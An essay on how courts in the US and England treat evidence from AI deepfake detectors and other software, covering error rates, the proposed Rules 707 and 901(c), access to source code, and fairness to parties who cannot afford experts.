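If a detector flags 2 percent of genuine videos and misses 40 percent of fakes, a flag is strong evidence that a video is fake, but a clean result is weak evidence that it is genuine. A judge could sensibly admit a flag and exclude a clean result.

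Neither Daubert nor Rule 702 sets a maximum error rate. Independent testing is not one of Daubert's five factors, although judges can consider it. In 1995, a federal appeals court reconsidering Daubert asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. A vendor's own figure can easily pass as the "known" error rate if the other side doesn't know enough to challenge it.

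### Rulings on what detectors produce

Courts have reached different results on evidence from gunshot sensors. In *State v. Hill* (2014), Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit ShotSpotter evidence under Daubert. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on the scientific reliability of such evidence before admitting it.

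The Nebraska ruling is weaker support for the product than it may seem. An appeals court reviewing this kind of decision generally asks whether the trial judge acted within reasonable limits, and it doesn't test the sensors. But later judges can cite the ruling, and a product may seem established because courts have admitted its evidence before.

Rulings on a deepfake detector's score are much harder to find. One of the closest is *State v. Puloka* (2024), in which a Washington State judge excluded a phone video of a shooting after the defence had sharpened it with AI software. The software had added detail the camera never recorded. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), the court worried that the enhanced picture would capture the jury's attention. A score of "97 percent fake" could have a similar effect, especially on jurors who read it as the chance that the video is fake.

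### Output from someone who "pressed the button"

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, but a party can try to offer a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, describes this gap. Its example is a witness who merely "pressed the button" to run a face recognition search and has no idea how the system works.

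A party might also use Rule 902(13), which lets a written certificate authenticate a computer's output. The other side probably can't get that output excluded as hearsay, because the hearsay rule exists so that lawyers can cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A vendor's software could therefore face less scrutiny than a scientist who reached the same conclusion.

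People disagree about how often this happens. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, called it an anticipatory problem and said judges can already insist on an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders are already seeing such evidence. Owens accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but wanted more scrutiny when police run that copy through an AI tool to infer who knows whom. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value.

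The Justice Department is right that a judge who notices the problem can deal with it under the current rules. The gap matters most when neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer notices that a printout contains an opinion.

### Rule 707 and its redraft

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, the evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a witness would. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

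By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments on proposed Rule of Evidence 707. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony. The Justice Department wrote that the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Several critics feared that lawyers would treat a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission not to call one.

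Another objection was that Rule 702 describes human experts. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called for separate standards for machines. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts rules for the committee, objected that the same software would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

The May 2026 redraft keeps Rule 702's four requirements but covers only "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", to exclude faxes and emails. It also drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. Most importantly for detectors, a party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge may accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances".

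A draft note to the rule lists what judges should consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether its records allow someone to reproduce the result
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose

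The fourth item could pressure vendors whose licences forbid testing, because a prosecutor who relied on such a product would have to explain to the judge why nobody else could check it.

### Could a validation test replace the expert?

The committee considered three versions of the redraft. One always required an expert to establish that the evidence was admissible, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which allows exceptions, because some commenters had argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable.

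There are good reasons to rely on tests. No expert can fully explain why a neural network gave a particular video a score of 0.87, so testimony about how the network works may impress a jury without showing that the score is right. A large blind test directly measures how often the detector is wrong, which is what PCAST wanted for forensic methods. One public test could also be used in thousands of cases, while experts charge for each case.

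Someone still has to explain whether the test applies to the case. A lawyer can question an expert, but not a test report, about whether a messaging app's compression affects the score or whether the police used the version that the laboratory tested. The party offering the detector's result also chooses which test to show the court. A lawyer can ask an expert about the tests that went badly, if the expert knows of them.

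The draft is stricter about neural networks than the exception suggests. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (December 2025) said that a party could overcome the problem of an unexplainable system by showing how the machine was trained and proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The May 2026 note requires the party to show the training "through an expert", though another passage still allows for convincing tests without an expert. Together, the two passages suggest that a deepfake detector would usually need both a test and an expert.

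That is probably the right rule for now. Courts can rely heavily on official tests of breath-alcohol devices because a government laboratory checks a stable product against a public specification. Deepfake detectors change often and have no such specification. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, assumed the redraft would let an expert testify by affidavit in some cases. This would cost less but give the other side less chance to question the expert.

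### When someone says a recording is fake

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), the Iowa Supreme Court held that raising the possibility of a deepfake was not enough to keep a video out of evidence. Otherwise, a party could exclude a genuine video just by calling it fake.

Cases are harder when the challenger has some evidence, and courts have handled them differently. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, a New York appeals court excluded a video challenged as a deepfake because it was not sufficiently authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that parties would now have to prove that their videos were not deepfakes. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. Another court let the jury weigh a defendant's claim that a video of a sexual assault was a deepfake. A deepfake case in New Hampshire ended in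 an acquittal in 2026, but acquittals usually come without reasons, so they give other courts little guidance.

The committee has drafted a second rule, 901(c), for these disputes. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the video would usually no longer be enough, because a good deepfake could fool the witness too.

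It is unclear whether a detector's flag would satisfy the first step. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of supporting facts that Capra has proposed adding to the draft note. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody, but not a detector's score.

If a flag from any one detector were enough to challenge a video, challengers could try detectors until one flagged it. Suppose 20 free detectors each flag 5 percent of genuine videos and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one flags a given genuine video is 64 percent. Real detectors share some mistakes, which lowers the chance, but a judge should still ask how many detectors the challenger tried.

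At the second step, the judge could look at a detector's score even if the jury would never see it, because most evidence rules don't bind judges when they decide what to admit. The decision could then depend on how likely the judge thought it was that the video was fake before seeing the score. If the judge put the chance at 1 percent, a flag from the 95 percent accurate detector described earlier would raise it to only 16 percent, and the judge would admit the video. Starting from 10 percent, the same flag would raise the chance to 68 percent, and the judge would exclude it. The draft includes no guidance on how judges should make that initial estimate.

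The committee also doubts that it needs the rule yet. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge. But the survey counts challenges, so it would miss a fake that nobody questioned. One judge described a defendant who had fabricated audiovisual evidence that got another person indicted. According to Brinsa, the fabricator was a confidential informant in Texas, and nobody has established whether generative AI was involved. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

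### The October 2026 meeting

In May the committee decided not to send the revised Rule 707 out for another round of comments. It scheduled both AI rules for discussion with technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting, which took place in Boston on 15 October.

According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with Anderson's warning.

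The warning is too broad as a description of today's products, since the best detectors still catch most fakes in some outside tests, but as a prediction it gives courts a good reason to ask for recent tests. Anderson and Norder have both worked on ways to label AI content, the main alternative to detecting it, so they may favour labels. They also know more than most people about what new models can produce.

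Neither rule is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Under existing rules, judges can still ask all the questions in the draft note, but they will have to remember to do so themselves.

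### A free tool whose algorithms vote

Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free deepfake detection tool for courts. The tool would help people who can't afford an expert, and a court could use it without relying on either party's vendor. Grossman earlier worked with Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, on a proposal to amend the US rules of evidence.

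The tool runs several algorithms and combines their results by vote. In two real situations as of October 2026, the algorithms disagreed too much for the result to be useful.

Giving no answer when a tool's algorithms disagree is better than making a confident guess. Suppose five algorithms are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. A simple majority is right 94 percent of the time. If the tool answers only when at least four agree, 99 percent of its answers are right, but it gives no answer for about a quarter of files. Algorithms that share mistakes would do worse, because they could all agree on a wrong answer.

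Files disputed in court are also likely to be harder than average to classify, since an obvious fake may never lead to a dispute. The algorithms may disagree about a compressed clip with no original, for example. The tool could therefore do well in a general test and still give no answer in many of the cases where a judge wants one. To use its answers as evidence, a court would need to know the error rates for the combined vote and how often the tool gives no answer.

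### Source code and trade secrets

A defendant who wants to challenge a detector may need information that only the vendor has. The leading case concerns TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to the program's source code and related documents, under a protective order.

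The company had offered a more limited inspection if the defence accepted $1 million in liability for mishandling its secrets. It also argued that validation studies were a better guide to reliability than the code, which had about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The court replied that independent reviewers had found serious faults in other DNA programs, and that a protective order could guard the company's secrets.

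Under *Pickett*, judges decide whether a defendant may examine a program by considering whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the vendor's property, and the facts of the case. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey appeals court applied similar reasoning to face recognition. It ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the system that had produced a lead in a robbery case, even though they did not plan to use the match at trial.

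Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy because a competitor could copy leaked code, and a forger with a copy of a detector could adjust fakes until they passed. A protective order reduces both risks, but it can't undo a leak. Some small vendors might stop selling to the police if they expected to hand over their code regularly.

Source code is also less useful for checking a deepfake detector than for checking a DNA program. Much of a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can find its false positive rate by reading them. The defence would usually learn more from the vendor's validation data and from running the same version on files it chooses. Code review can still reveal an ordinary programming mistake, such as a step that silently discards part of a video. If a court can order only one kind of access, permission to test the product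 is probably more useful than the code, and it exposes fewer of the vendor's secrets.

### England's presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 1999, a law passed in 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it increasingly impractical as computers became more complex.

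The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a till receipt or a phone bill. Its danger became clear in the Post Office scandal. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon indicated that money was missing. Horizon had faults, but the defendants had to produce evidence of them, and the Post Office and its supplier held the records.

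In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began a public consultation on changing how criminal courts treat evidence from software. It wanted to separate this evidence from routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone worked. Some lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed that a party relying on software should disclose the software's known faults and how its operator handles them. Such disclosure would have helped the Horizon defendants, who were often told that nobody else was having problems.

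Disclosing faults is not enough for detectors, because a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate will wrongly flag one genuine video in 20 even when it works as its developer intended. The presumption that a computer was working properly concerns only malfunctions, so a court that applies it still has no reason to assume the detector's answer is right. English judges can ask about the reliability of expert evidence, but they need to recognise that a detector's score is more like an opinion than an automatic record such as a phone bill.

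### When only one side can afford an expert

The usual defence of admitting doubtful evidence is that the other side can attack it. In Daubert, the US Supreme Court called cross-examination and contrary evidence the traditional way to deal with "shaky but admissible" evidence. A well-prepared lawyer can challenge a detector's result by showing, for example, that the operator used the wrong threshold, ran an outdated version or ignored a warning about file quality.

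These questions reveal mistakes in using the detector, but they can't produce an error rate that nobody has measured. If a lawyer asks for the false positive rate and the operator says "I don't know", the jury may become more sceptical or may assume that someone at the company knows. If a company employee answers "97 percent accurate", a lawyer without an expert may not know to ask what counted as an error.

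The problem is worse for people who can't afford an expert. US courts can pay for one when a criminal defendant can't, but the defence usually has to persuade the judge that it needs one. Parents in a custody dispute generally have no right to a court-funded expert. Furman suggested that deepfake disputes may appear first in state courts, for example in family cases, where many people don't have a lawyer.

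Cross-examination therefore can't replace prior testing, especially when one side can't pay for an expert. The party offering a detector's result should have to produce a test of that version on similar files and share the data with the other side. If no such test exists, the judge should normally exclude the result instead of leaving the jury to guess how reliable it is.

A strict rule can hurt poorer parties too. A defendant who believes a police video is fake may have only a free detector to challenge it with, and the rule would exclude that evidence as well. Federal judges can reduce the unfairness by appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706, though someone still has to pay the expert. A flag from the free detector could be a reason to make that appointment, even if it is too unreliable to show to a jury.
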